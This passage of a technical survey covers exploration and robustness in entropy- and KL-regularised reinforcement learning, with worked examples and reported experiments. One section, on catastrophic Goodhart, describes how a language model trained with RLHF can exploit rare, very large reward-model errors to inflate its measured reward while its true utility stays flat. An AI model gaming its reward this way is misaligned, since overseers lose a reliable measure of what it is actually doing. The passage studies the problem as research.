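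Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the bonus. In each round, their algorithm fits a reward function to past data and samples an action from the soft policy for that estimate. The regularised regret over T rounds still grows only as a power of log T. Their proof uses the fact that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two soft policies give an action differ by at most a factor of e^(2/α). Data collected under earlier policies therefore covers every action the current policy is likely to take. After t rounds, the average squared error of the reward estimate falls roughly as e^(2/α)/t, and summing 1/t over all rounds gives roughly log T.

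| Algorithm | Uses a bonus? | Bound on regularised regret, up to constants and minor logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, contextual bandits | Yes | (d/α) log(NT) |
| Ji and colleagues, K actions | Yes | (K/α) log² T or √(KT), depending on α |
| Wang and colleagues, contextual bandits | No | (e^(2/α)/α) log T log(NT) |

Here N is the number of reward functions that the agent considers possible, and d is the "eluder dimension", which measures roughly how often new data can surprise the agent. Without a bonus, the bound no longer depends on d, but it includes the factor e^(2/α), which is 7.4 at α = 1 and about 490 million at α = 0.1.

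Wang and colleagues compared both approaches in a small synthetic problem with three contexts, three actions and five possible reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, sampling without a bonus had much lower regularised regret than the algorithm with a bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was weak, sampling without a bonus sometimes stayed with a poor action and did worse. A strong penalty makes exploration easier partly because the target, the soft optimal policy, is then close to the prior and keeps trying other actions anyway.

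### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) presents a simple problem in which choosing actions at random is a poor way to explore. An agent chooses repeatedly from N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Each of the others gives slightly less than 1, and the agent knows this. After trying the second action once, the agent knows which action is best.

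The expected reward of the unknown action is 0. With 100 actions and α = 1, the soft policy therefore chooses it with probability

1/(1 + 99e) = 0.37%

| α | Probability of trying the unknown action | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 2.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 730 |
| 1 | 0.37% | 270 |
| ∞ | 1% | 100 |

Raising the temperature helps, but even an agent that ignores rewards and acts at random waits 100 rounds on average. The soft policy would also behave the same if the second action were certain to pay 0, because it uses only the expected reward. That is the same in both cases, though trying the action is worthwhile only in the uncertain case.

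The best learner tries the unknown action immediately whenever more than three rounds remain. If the reward is 2, the learner loses nothing. If the reward is −2, the learner gets 3 less than it would have from the safe action and never tries the unknown action again. Its average regret is therefore 1.5, regardless of the number of actions.

Thompson sampling, a much older method, does almost as well. The agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. Here it tries the unknown action with probability one half in each round until it does. If the action's reward is 2, the agent loses 1 on average before trying it; if the reward is −2, it loses 3 by trying it once, so the average regret is 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature.

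Unlike the randomness of a soft policy, the randomness in Thompson sampling reflects the agent's uncertainty and stops once that uncertainty is resolved. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute the problem to using exponentiated rewards as a stand-in for the probability that an action is optimal. They accept that algorithms from this framework can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

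### Reaching distant states

The same weakness becomes more serious when the agent has to choose correctly many times in a row. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and drops one row with every move, going either left or right. Each move right brings a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random reaches the corner about once in a thousand episodes if it needs 10 moves, and about once in a million if it needs 20.

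In versions with a table of values for each state, Thompson sampling and K-learning, a modified soft method, coped well with larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same with small neural networks. On *bsuite*, a collection of short tests of different abilities, soft Q-learning did markedly worse than the other two on the exploration tasks. It also did worse on some basic tasks with more actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to the temperature, which they had tuned for DeepSea and which caused too many random actions elsewhere.

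DeepSea also shows why a policy with high action entropy can still cover states poorly. In a variant where each of 20 moves either keeps the agent in its column or takes it one column to the right, a uniform policy has the highest possible entropy in every state, 0.693 nats per move. But most of its paths end near the middle of the bottom row, and it reaches the right-hand corner on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

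Suppose the agent instead goes right with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2), where t is the number of moves so far and k is the number of those that went right. Each move right then makes another more likely. This policy is equally likely to end in each of the 21 columns, so it reaches the corner in one episode out of 21 on average. Its action entropy averages only 0.557 nats per move, so training an agent only to maximise action entropy would produce the uniform policy instead.

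The entropy of the state-action pairs an agent visits equals the entropy of the states plus the average entropy of its actions in those states. An entropy bonus on the policy includes only the second term. Some methods reward the first term directly, but covering all states evenly differs from seeking information, since an agent may already know some of those states well.

### Adding uncertainty to the objective

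K-learning keeps the soft policy but replaces the expected reward of each action with a more optimistic score. For a single decision, the score is

α log E[exp(r/α)]

where the average runs over the rewards that the agent believes are possible. The algorithm also sets the temperature itself, by minimising the resulting soft value. In the problem with 100 actions, this gives a temperature of about 0.13. The unknown action then scores 1.91 instead of 0, and the agent chooses it 92% of the time. After one try the uncertainty is gone, the best temperature falls to zero, and the agent always takes the better action. O'Donoghue and colleagues report an average regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning, regardless of the number of actions.

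K-learning uses the same formula that led exact inference to favour bad gambles, but it averages over the agent's beliefs about a fixed reward, and its optimism disappears as the agent learns what that reward is. In the earlier example, every gamble was a new draw, so losing one did not improve the agent's later choices.

When there are many states, K-learning adds a bonus of σ²/(2αn) to the expected reward of an action that the agent has tried n times in that state, where σ is a constant. The soft value equation carries this bonus back to earlier states, which encourages the agent to move towards unfamiliar states. K-learning's bound on ordinary regret, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, matches the best bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

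Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, looked for the quantity the inference model should have computed. They show that an agent can still explore badly when it chooses actions with the probabilities that are a natural candidate, namely the probability, given its beliefs, that each action is optimal in each state.

The example is a chain of L states. In each state, the agent can leave the chain for no reward or go right for a small penalty. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. Going right therefore has a 50% chance of being optimal in each state. On a long chain, an agent that chooses afresh in each state with these odds will go right at least once and then leave before the last state in almost half of all episodes, which is not optimal whether the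 final reward is 1 or −1.

| How the agent chooses | Goes right in the first state | Goes right in later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 50% | 50% | Grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Probability that the action is optimal | 50% | 50% | Grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| The same, given that all earlier actions were optimal | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 100% | 2 |
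| VAPOR | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The third row solves the problem because an agent that has already gone right must, if that was optimal, be in the world where the last state pays 1. It therefore continues to the end. The required probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. With known dynamics, it chooses the probability λ of visiting each state and action so as to maximise

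Σ λ ( expected reward + σ √(−2 log λ) )

where σ measures how uncertain the agent is about the reward for that state and action. The second term is equivalent to an optimism bonus plus an entropy bonus on visits, with a separate temperature of σ/√(−2 log λ) for each state and action. Both bonuses disappear as σ falls to zero. The agent therefore stops randomising in familiar parts of the environment while continuing to explore elsewhere.

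VAPOR's bound on ordinary regret, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, is close to the best possible. On DeepSea, with ten random seeds, it needed the fewest episodes as the grid grew, ahead of Thompson sampling and K-learning. A simpler version, VAPOR-lite, leaves out the entropy of states because that term is hard to optimise with neural networks. It combines an uncertainty bonus with an action-entropy bonus that is larger for unfamiliar actions. On 57 Atari games with five seeds, VAPOR-lite reached the peak score of a standard actor–critic agent in about half as many frames. It needed about two-thirds as many frames as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

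Directed exploration does not require a random policy. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, change the reward in the inference model to

(1 − u) × expected reward + u × uncertainty

where u rises from 0 to 1 as the agent becomes less certain about a state and action. They then solve the problem with ordinary value iteration and no entropy bonus. Their bounds on ordinary regret come close to the theoretical limit when the agent interacts for long enough. In Loop, a small test with two circular paths, the agent earned an average of 395 over 1,000 steps, compared with 377 for Thompson sampling and 233 for an agent that planned with its average beliefs and had no bonus.

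Ma and Lee also found that Thompson sampling became less effective as DeepSea grew, unlike in the tests by O'Donoghue and colleagues. They suggest that their version of Thompson sampling drew new worlds too often. Their own method depends on the agent starting with reasonable beliefs. An agent that starts out confident and wrong has little uncertainty to investigate and may keep taking a worse action forever.

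For continuous control, MaxInfoRL adds an information bonus to soft actor–critic. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, update the policy in each state to maximise

E[ Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a|s) + α₂ I(s, a) ]

The last term estimates the information gain, which is how much the outcome of an action should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics and rewards. To estimate it, the method trains several models of the environment and measures how much their predictions disagree. Each predicted quantity contributes log(1 + disagreement/noise), with both expressed as variances. This is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.01 when the disagreement is 1% of the noise. The screen of static from the earlier example would therefore stop attracting the agent once the models' predictions agreed on how random it is.

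Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on tasks that penalized large actions, so random movement lowered the agent's reward and staying still avoided the penalty. Soft actor–critic struggled, especially at balancing a pole on a cart and at walking, while the version with information gain performed best. Methods that only explored for a period before pursuing reward also beat soft actor–critic, but the researchers had to tune the length of that period by hand. In a pendulum task, the agent with the information bonus covered the possible positions and speeds much faster than soft actor–critic and learned to swing the pendulum upright within 10,000 steps.

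The advantage was smaller when exploration was easy. On a simulated humanoid robot, the information bonus improved performance overall but slightly delayed learning to stand, a task that mainly requires stability. All the comparisons used five random seeds. Training the extra models takes more computation. The proof that average regret falls to zero covers only bandits.

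## Robustness to changed rewards

For any policy, expected reward minus the weighted complexity penalty equals the lowest return the policy could get if an adversary changed the rewards within a certain set. An agent that maximises this penalised objective therefore maximises its worst-case return over that set. Within the set, the adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others.

### The penalty as an adversary

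Take a single decision with rewards r(a), and let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a. A negative Δ(a) raises it. Brekelmans and colleagues show that a KL penalty corresponds to an adversary with the limit

Σ_a π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

To see why, define q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α). The limit means that q adds up to at most 1. Since Δ(a) = α log [q(a)/π₀(a)], the change costs the agent

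Σ_a π(a) Δ(a) = α KL(π‖π₀) − α KL(π‖q)

The last divergence is never negative when q adds up to 1 or less, so the loss cannot exceed α KL(π‖π₀). The adversary reaches this maximum by setting q = π, which gives the worst-case change

Δ(a) = α log [ π(a)/π₀(a) ]

The adversary lowers the reward of every action that the agent chooses more often than the prior does, and raises the others. For any changed reward r′ = r − Δ within the limit,

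Σ_a π(a) r′(a) ≥ Σ_a π(a) r(a) − α KL(π‖π₀)

This is an example of convex duality, which expresses a convex penalty as the maximum of many linear functions. Here, each linear function is one possible change to the rewards.

With this limit, the adversary cannot lower the average reward under the prior, because the exponential is convex, and cannot lower any single reward by more than α log [1/π₀(a)]. With three equally likely actions and α = 0.5, that maximum is 0.549, and the adversary can approach it only by raising the other two rewards by ever larger amounts. If the prior is instead 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with the same α, the first reward can fall by up to 1.15 but the third by only 0.11. The guarantee therefore covers larger drops in reward for actions that are unlikely under the prior.

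### Indifference and equilibrium

In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, a uniform prior and α = 0.5, the soft optimal policy had a soft value of 0.746. The worst-case change for this policy lowers the first reward by 0.254 and the second by 0.054, and raises the third by 0.746. All three actions then earn 0.746.

| Policy | Return with the original rewards | Return when every action earns 0.746 | Worst return within the limit |
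|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prior | 0.600 | 0.746 | 0.600 |
| Soft optimal policy | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Always the first action | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.451 |

When all actions earn the same, the agent is indifferent between them. Brekelmans and colleagues credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with pointing out this condition for single decisions and connecting it to game theory. Indifference marks an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The adversary has already made the worst possible change for the agent's policy, and the agent cannot gain because every policy now earns 0.746. The soft optimal policy therefore guarantees 0.746, and no policy can guarantee more.

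Other policies do not leave the agent indifferent between actions. For example, if the agent follows the prior, the adversary does best by leaving the rewards unchanged, and the agent could then do better by taking the first action more often.

An agent that is indifferent between actions still has to keep choosing them with the same probabilities. If it always took the first action, the adversary could lower that action's reward and raise the other two. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat.

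The worst-case reward change makes the agent indifferent only between actions that it uses. Under a KL penalty, the agent uses every action that the prior allows, but some other penalties let it drop actions. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions, which earn 1.1 and 0.8, and a penalty of 0.1 times half the χ² divergence from a uniform prior. The best policy always takes the first action. The worst-case change lowers the first reward to 1.05 and raises the second to 0.95, so the agent still prefers the first action.

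### Many steps

In a multi-step task, the same limit applies separately in every state, and the guarantee covers the discounted return. For the soft optimal policy, the worst-case change to the reward for action a in state s is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the amount by which the soft value of the action exceeds the soft value of the state.

In Murphy's column of cells with α = 0.5, this adversary lowers the reward for each move down by 0.18 to 0.19 and raises the reward for each move up by 0.28 to 0.31. Leaving at the top from cell 1 now earns 0.31. An agent that moves down three times loses 0.19 and 0.18 on the first two moves and earns 0.81 on the last, so its discounted return is also 0.31. Every other policy has the same expected return from cell 1.

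Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving onto it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A weaker penalty led to a nearly deterministic policy and smaller worst-case changes.

### Entropy or divergence

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a similar theorem for the entropy bonus but drew less favourable conclusions. They wrote that maximum-entropy training does not make a policy robust for the reward it was trained on. They were also surprised to find that raising the temperature shrinks the set of rewards the guarantee covers.

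Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to the use of entropy instead of a divergence. An entropy bonus replaces the prior probabilities with weights of 1, so the adversary's limit becomes

Σ_a exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

If the rewards are unchanged, each term equals 1. With three actions, the sum is 3, so the original reward lies outside the set. The worst-case change becomes α log π(a), which is never positive, so this adversary only raises rewards. In the three-action example, it raises all three rewards to 1.295.

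| α | Agent's return with the original rewards | Guarantee, KL penalty | Guarantee, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.903 | 1.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 1.295 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.684 | 1.782 |

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty produce the same policy, but their guarantees cover different sets of rewards. The entropy set is the KL set with α log 3 added to every reward, and that constant grows with the temperature α. The return guaranteed under the entropy bonus is higher than what the agent earns with the original rewards, so that guarantee can only apply to rewards under which the agent earns more. Both theorems are correct, but only the KL guarantee covers the training reward. Raising the temperature enlarges the KL set but lowers its guaranteed return.

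The disagreement is partly about context. Eysenbach and Levine make their remark about the training reward just after commenting on changed dynamics, where their theorem requires the agent to train on a more pessimistic reward. Brekelmans and colleagues object mainly to the plots of reward sets. Eysenbach and Levine also caution that a larger set is not always better, since a policy that must be robust to everything may have to do nothing.

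### Which rewards are in the set

The limit used by Brekelmans and colleagues depends on the prior and the temperature but not on the policy. The set of possible changes is therefore the same for every policy, although each policy has its own worst case within it.

Eysenbach and Levine instead apply the limit to an average over the states the policy visits. Their adversary can make a large change in one state if it compensates in others, and it can concentrate on the states the agent visits most. This allows more reward changes for any one policy, but the set of allowed changes then depends on the policy. To find which policy does best over a single list of possible rewards, a designer needs a fixed set.

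*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the duality to any convex penalty, including penalties on how often the agent visits each state and action. It expresses the worst-case change in terms of state values instead of the policy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) instead start from a set of rewards that the designer wants to cover and derive the penalty from it.

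According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the approach of Derman and colleagues links the KL penalty to a smaller set of rewards, which bounds each action's reward separately at the worst-case point. In the three-action example, every action would have to earn at least 0.746. Any policy would then earn at least 0.746, so the guarantee is trivial. The larger set is more informative because it includes cases where one action's reward falls below 0.746 and the other actions make up for it.

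### Tests with adversarial rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested soft actor–critic's robustness to changed rewards on four simulated control tasks, with α = 0.2 and five random seeds. They compared it with SVG-0, a method that trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with a version of ordinary reinforcement learning in which an adversary chooses the reward at each update. Soft actor–critic and SVG-0 both earned high returns with the original rewards, but only soft actor–critic did well with the worst-case rewards.

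This is weak evidence of robustness to mistaken rewards. The researchers calculated the worst-case reward as r − log π(a|s), so its average is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy. Soft actor–critic was trained to maximise the same quantity, apart from the weight on entropy. The experiment shows that soft actor–critic optimises its own objective better than the other methods do.

In another experiment, they chose rewards without reference to the policy. For each of ten bandit problems with five actions, they drew five reward functions at random and looked for a policy with a high return under the worst of the five. They searched for a new reward function whose robust set contained all five, then computed the maximum-entropy policy for it. On average, this policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case return. A uniform policy achieved 60%, and a policy optimal for the lowest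 of each action's five rewards achieved 56%.

The entropy bonus can therefore help with a list of possible rewards, but only if the designers know the list and train on a reward built from it. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a suitable reward exists for any list. Their proof uses the logarithm of the best worst-case policy as the reward, so designers would already need that policy to build the reward this way.

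### When the reward is wrong

Most mistakes in a reward do not come with compensating increases elsewhere. Suppose the first action in the example really earns 0.5 instead of 1, and the other rewards are correct. This change is outside the limit. A weaker guarantee still applies, because for any true reward r′

return under r′ ≥ V − α log Σ_a π₀(a) exp( [r(a) − r′(a)]/α )

where V is the soft value for the training reward. The last term is 0.226 here, so the soft optimal policy is certain to earn at least 0.520. It actually earns 0.574. An agent that always takes the first action earns 0.5, so the penalty does help a little. But a designer who knew that only the first reward was in doubt could choose the second action every time and earn 0.8 either way.

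A large mistake in the training reward makes the guarantee useless. If the first action actually earns −10, the lower bound is −9.70 and the soft optimal policy earns −5.24. The policy chooses this harmful action 55% of the time because the action has the highest training reward. The agent cannot detect the mistake during training because it observes only the training reward.

The guarantee is also only a minimum return, so another policy can still do better when the rewards change. Suppose the true rewards are 0.746, 0.746 and 10, which is within the limit. The soft optimal policy earns 1.44, well above its guarantee, but an agent that followed the prior would earn 3.83.

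Increasing the adversary's budget doesn't make the agent more cautious. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with an extra budget ε, which lowers the worst-case return by exactly ε for every policy. For a single decision, this lets the adversary take a further ε off every reward. The best policy stays the same, so designers can change the kind of error the agent prepares for only through the prior and the temperature.

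Random choice can also help when the agent does not know its goal but can keep trying. In Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 example, someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars, and a policy that always looks in the same jar may never find it. If the agent cannot remember earlier attempts, the best policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that it holds the cookie. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the agent should look in the more likely jar two-thirds of the time, and will need 1.8 attempts on average.

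This policy is the maximum-entropy solution for a reward of ½ log p at α = 1, where p is the probability that a jar holds the cookie. An agent trained on that reward handles its uncertainty well, but only because its designers put their beliefs about the goal into the reward. An agent with memory would try the likelier jar first and then the other, and would need 1.2 attempts on average.

### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

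Some rewards in a robust set differ in form but lead to the same behaviour. Potential-based reward shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along the agent's path, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

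Liu and colleagues argue that an adversary searching the full set of possible rewards can waste effort on equivalent ones. In their smallest example, two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1. The possible pairs of rewards form a square, but only the difference between the two rewards affects which policy is better, so a line can represent every distinct case. Their method keeps one representative from each group of equivalent rewards. In a small grid world with an explicit adversary, this led to a higher worst-case return than searching the full set.

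For larger tasks, they train a neural network to estimate Φ, subtract the shaping term from the reward, and train an agent with an entropy bonus or KL penalty. They prove that the projection leaves the optimal worst-case return unchanged. Shaping shifts every policy's return equally, so it doesn't change the best policy under the penalty either. Any gain should therefore come from easier training rather than a more robust objective.

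The gains in training were substantial. Across eight tasks in simulated control, Atari games and robotic manipulation, with five random seeds, average returns with the original rewards rose by 18% under the entropy bonus and 39% under the KL penalty. In one of the tests of robustness, the researchers added random shifts to the training reward that could make walking backwards worthwhile, then measured returns with the original reward. The results for the two-legged Walker2d robot with an entropy bonus were:

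| Training reward | Standard method | With the shaping term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,862 | 3,386 |
| Shifted, radius 3 | −260 | −188 |

Removing the shaping term helped in both cases, but neither agent walked forwards successfully after training on the shifted reward. Larger shifts also sharply reduced returns for the simulated HalfCheetah, while three other tasks were less sensitive. These shifts changed which direction the reward favoured, and the penalty gives an agent no way to recover the original goal.

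### Heavy-tailed errors

A learned reward can also contain rare but very large errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, uses a reward that another model learned from people's judgements. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this penalty prevents the language model from exploiting errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

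The measured reward can be written as true utility plus an error X. The effect of optimizing it depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls under the original model. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A policy can then shift a share 10/x of its outputs to ones with such errors and leave the rest unchanged, which adds more than 10 to the average measured reward.

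| Error threshold x | Probability under the original model | Share of outputs under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

The policy can make its divergence from the prior arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger errors in the reward. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, changing 0.001% of the outputs can shift its average by at most 0.00001. At any temperature, the policy therefore has a much higher measured reward but almost the same true utility as the prior. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

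If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, optimal policies can reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens.

The adversarial guarantee fails in the same cases. The last term of the weaker guarantee is α log E[exp(X/α)], where X is the difference between the measured and true rewards and the average is over the original model's outputs. If X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this term equals 1/(2α), which is 0.5 at α = 1 and 5 at α = 0.1. If X is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite for every α, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on true utility.

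An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, shows that the problem can occur whether or not errors are independent of true utility. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy can maximise the measured reward while average utility stays at the original model's level. If true utility is heavy-tailed too, the average could fall without limit.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward could differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

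One suggestion in the discussion around the earlier post is to replace the KL penalty with a cap on how much more likely any action can become, which still yields positive utility when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, suppose no output may become more than 100 times as likely as under the original model. At most, the policy can then choose only from the 1% of outputs with the largest errors, whose average error is 20. Another suggestion is to penalise changes in which states and actions the agent visits.

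## Robustness to changed dynamics and noisy actions

An entropy bonus can make a policy more tolerant of changed dynamics in two ways. It can keep the policy using several routes to a goal, so that some still work when one fails. It can also keep the agent away from states where most actions lead to failure. Neither effect appears in every problem, and sometimes the bonus only adds noise to the actions.

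### When random choice helps

Robust planning looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a small decision problem with a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. One action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always takes the same action may never reach the good state. An agent that chooses between the actions by flipping a fair coin reaches it half the time, whatever p is.

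The coin flip works because the two actions cannot both be bad. If an adversary could set each action's transition probabilities separately, it would send both to the bad state, and randomising would not help.

### The dynamics theorem

Eysenbach and Levine prove a worst-case guarantee for episodes of T steps, with α = 1 and no discounting. Every reward must be positive. The agent trains with an entropy bonus on a transformed, "pessimistic" reward:

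r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

The last term is the entropy of the next state under the training dynamics p. The guarantee covers any changed dynamics p̃ for which

E[ Σ_t log Σ_a′,s′ p(s′|s_t, a′)/p̃(s′|s_t, a′) ] ≤ ε

where the average runs over the states that the agent visits under p. The ratio is large when a transition that was likely in training becomes rare. Since ε limits the total, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For all dynamics in this set,

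return under p̃ ≥ T exp(J − ε)

where J is the expected sum of pessimistic rewards and policy entropy under the training dynamics.

The published bound omits the term −ε and fails without it. If every reward is 1, an episode of ten steps returns 10 under any dynamics. With four equally likely moves and deterministic dynamics, J is 10 log 4, or 13.9 nats, so the published lower bound on the return is more than 10 million. The smallest budget ε that leaves any dynamics in the set is also 10 log 4, and subtracting it from J gives a bound of exactly 10.

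For a case where the dynamics matter, suppose an agent has four routes to a goal, all certain to work in training. Its return is 1 if it arrives and close to 0 otherwise. The adversary's budget limits the sum of 1/q over the four routes, where q is the probability that a route still works after the change. This sum is 4 before any change, and a budget of log 8 lets it rise to 8. The adversary can then lower q to 0.2 for one route, or to 0.5 for all four.

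| Policy | Worst-case chance of arriving | Chance guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 20% | 12.5% |
| Each route equally often | 50% | 50% |

The adversary can use its whole budget on one route against the first policy, but it has to weaken all four routes against the second. One extra nat of policy entropy offsets one extra nat of budget in the exponent of the bound.

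Eysenbach and Levine describe the changes in dynamics that a policy can handle as a robust set, which grows with the policy's entropy. The set's budget is T times the average sum of the policy's entropy and the changed dynamics' entropy, so it is at least the total policy entropy. They conclude that a higher temperature protects against larger changes.

### How the proof works

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. The return under p̃ equals an average over training episodes in which each episode has a weight, the ratio of its probability under p̃ to its probability under p. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm,

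log E_p̃[return] ≥ E_p[log return] − E_p[ Σ_t log (p/p̃) ]

Suppose a manoeuvre succeeds 90% of the time in training, for a return of 10, and otherwise returns 1. If the success rate falls to 70%, the true expected return is 7.3, and this inequality guarantees at least 7.07. The bound is looser at a success rate of 10%, where the true value is 1.9 and the guarantee is 1.37.

Applying the same inequality again splits the logarithm of the return into one term per step. The logarithm of the average reward per step is at least the average of the logarithms, so each step contributes (1/T) log r to the bound. This penalises uneven rewards. Rewards of 1 and 9 add up to 10, but the bound gives them the same value as two rewards of 3, which add up to 6.

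The remaining term, the sum of log (p/p̃), acts like an amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward. The convex duality behind the reward guarantee shows that, on average, this amount is at most ε minus the joint entropy of the action and the next state. The joint entropy is the policy's entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics, which explains the second term in the pessimistic reward. The argument lets the adversary subtract amounts that do not correspond to any valid probabilities, but this can only help the adversary, so the lower bound still holds.

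Eysenbach and Levine carry out this last step by replacing the limit on the adversary with a penalty of 1 per nat, and the constant ε then drops out of their expression.

### What the theorem does not cover

The guarantee becomes very weak in long tasks. With four actions and deterministic dynamics, the set is empty unless the budget is at least log 4 per step, so any policy that differs from uniform choice has a weaker bound. If the policy diverges from uniform by 0.5 nats per step for 100 steps, the bound shrinks by a factor of e⁵⁰.

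The logarithm also causes difficulties because many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a goal, and log 0 is minus infinity. Eysenbach and Levine point out that an agent trained on an ordinary reward is still solving some robust problem, but for a different reward. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, training on a reward ρ gives a guarantee about exp(Tρ), where T is the number of steps in an episode. Over 100 steps, a difference of 0.1 in ρ becomes a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee implies little about the reward that the designers chose.

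The set also excludes some simple changes. Blocking a route completely makes 1/q infinite, which exceeds any finite budget. In Eysenbach and Levine's worked example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can shift the next state by β only if it also increases the noise variance, because by their calculation the divergence is infinite if the variance stays the same. With the larger variance, the shift uses β²/2 nats of the budget, plus a constant.

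They acknowledge two further limits. Their set differs from those used in most robust-control methods, such as sets based on KL divergence, and maximum-entropy training may not be robust over those sets. The pessimistic reward also requires an estimate of how random the dynamics are in each state, unless that randomness is the same in every state.

An entropy bonus can provide only a lower bound here. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that no bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can equal the worst-case loss for every reward. If the reward is constant, changed dynamics cannot affect the return, so such a term would have to be zero for every policy. Because the term does not depend on the reward, it would then be zero for all other rewards too, including those for which changed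 dynamics do reduce the return.

### Experiments with changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine tested soft actor–critic on simulated robots after changing the environment. The robots' deterministic dynamics and continuous states violate the theorem's finite-entropy condition, and the experiments used ordinary rewards. The results therefore provide evidence about the method but do not test the bound.

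The first test changed the masses of simulated walking and hopping robots. It compared soft actor–critic with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) that train an agent against an adversary. Each result was averaged over five random seeds, with 30 episodes per seed. With a large temperature, soft actor–critic was competitive with both methods and sometimes better.

The robust methods used an older learning algorithm, DDPG, which could explain part of the difference. To check this, the researchers tested those methods with larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. These changes had little effect overall, although PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for the heaviest versions of the one-legged Hopper robot.

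Other tests changed the route to the goal. A robot arm learned to push a puck to a target and was then tested with three 3 cm wide blocks across the usual path. The agent trained with an entropy bonus often pushed the puck around the blocks, while the agent without one almost always hit them. Both agents used the same code, with α = 0.01 for the first and 0.00001 for the second, so the comparison isolates the bonus. The bonus similarly helped in a button-pressing task when the button was moved after training, because the robot had learned several poses for pressing it.

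In another version of the pushing task, the researchers moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Without this disturbance, the agents did well whatever temperature they were trained at. Only the agent trained at the highest temperature coped when the puck was moved farther.

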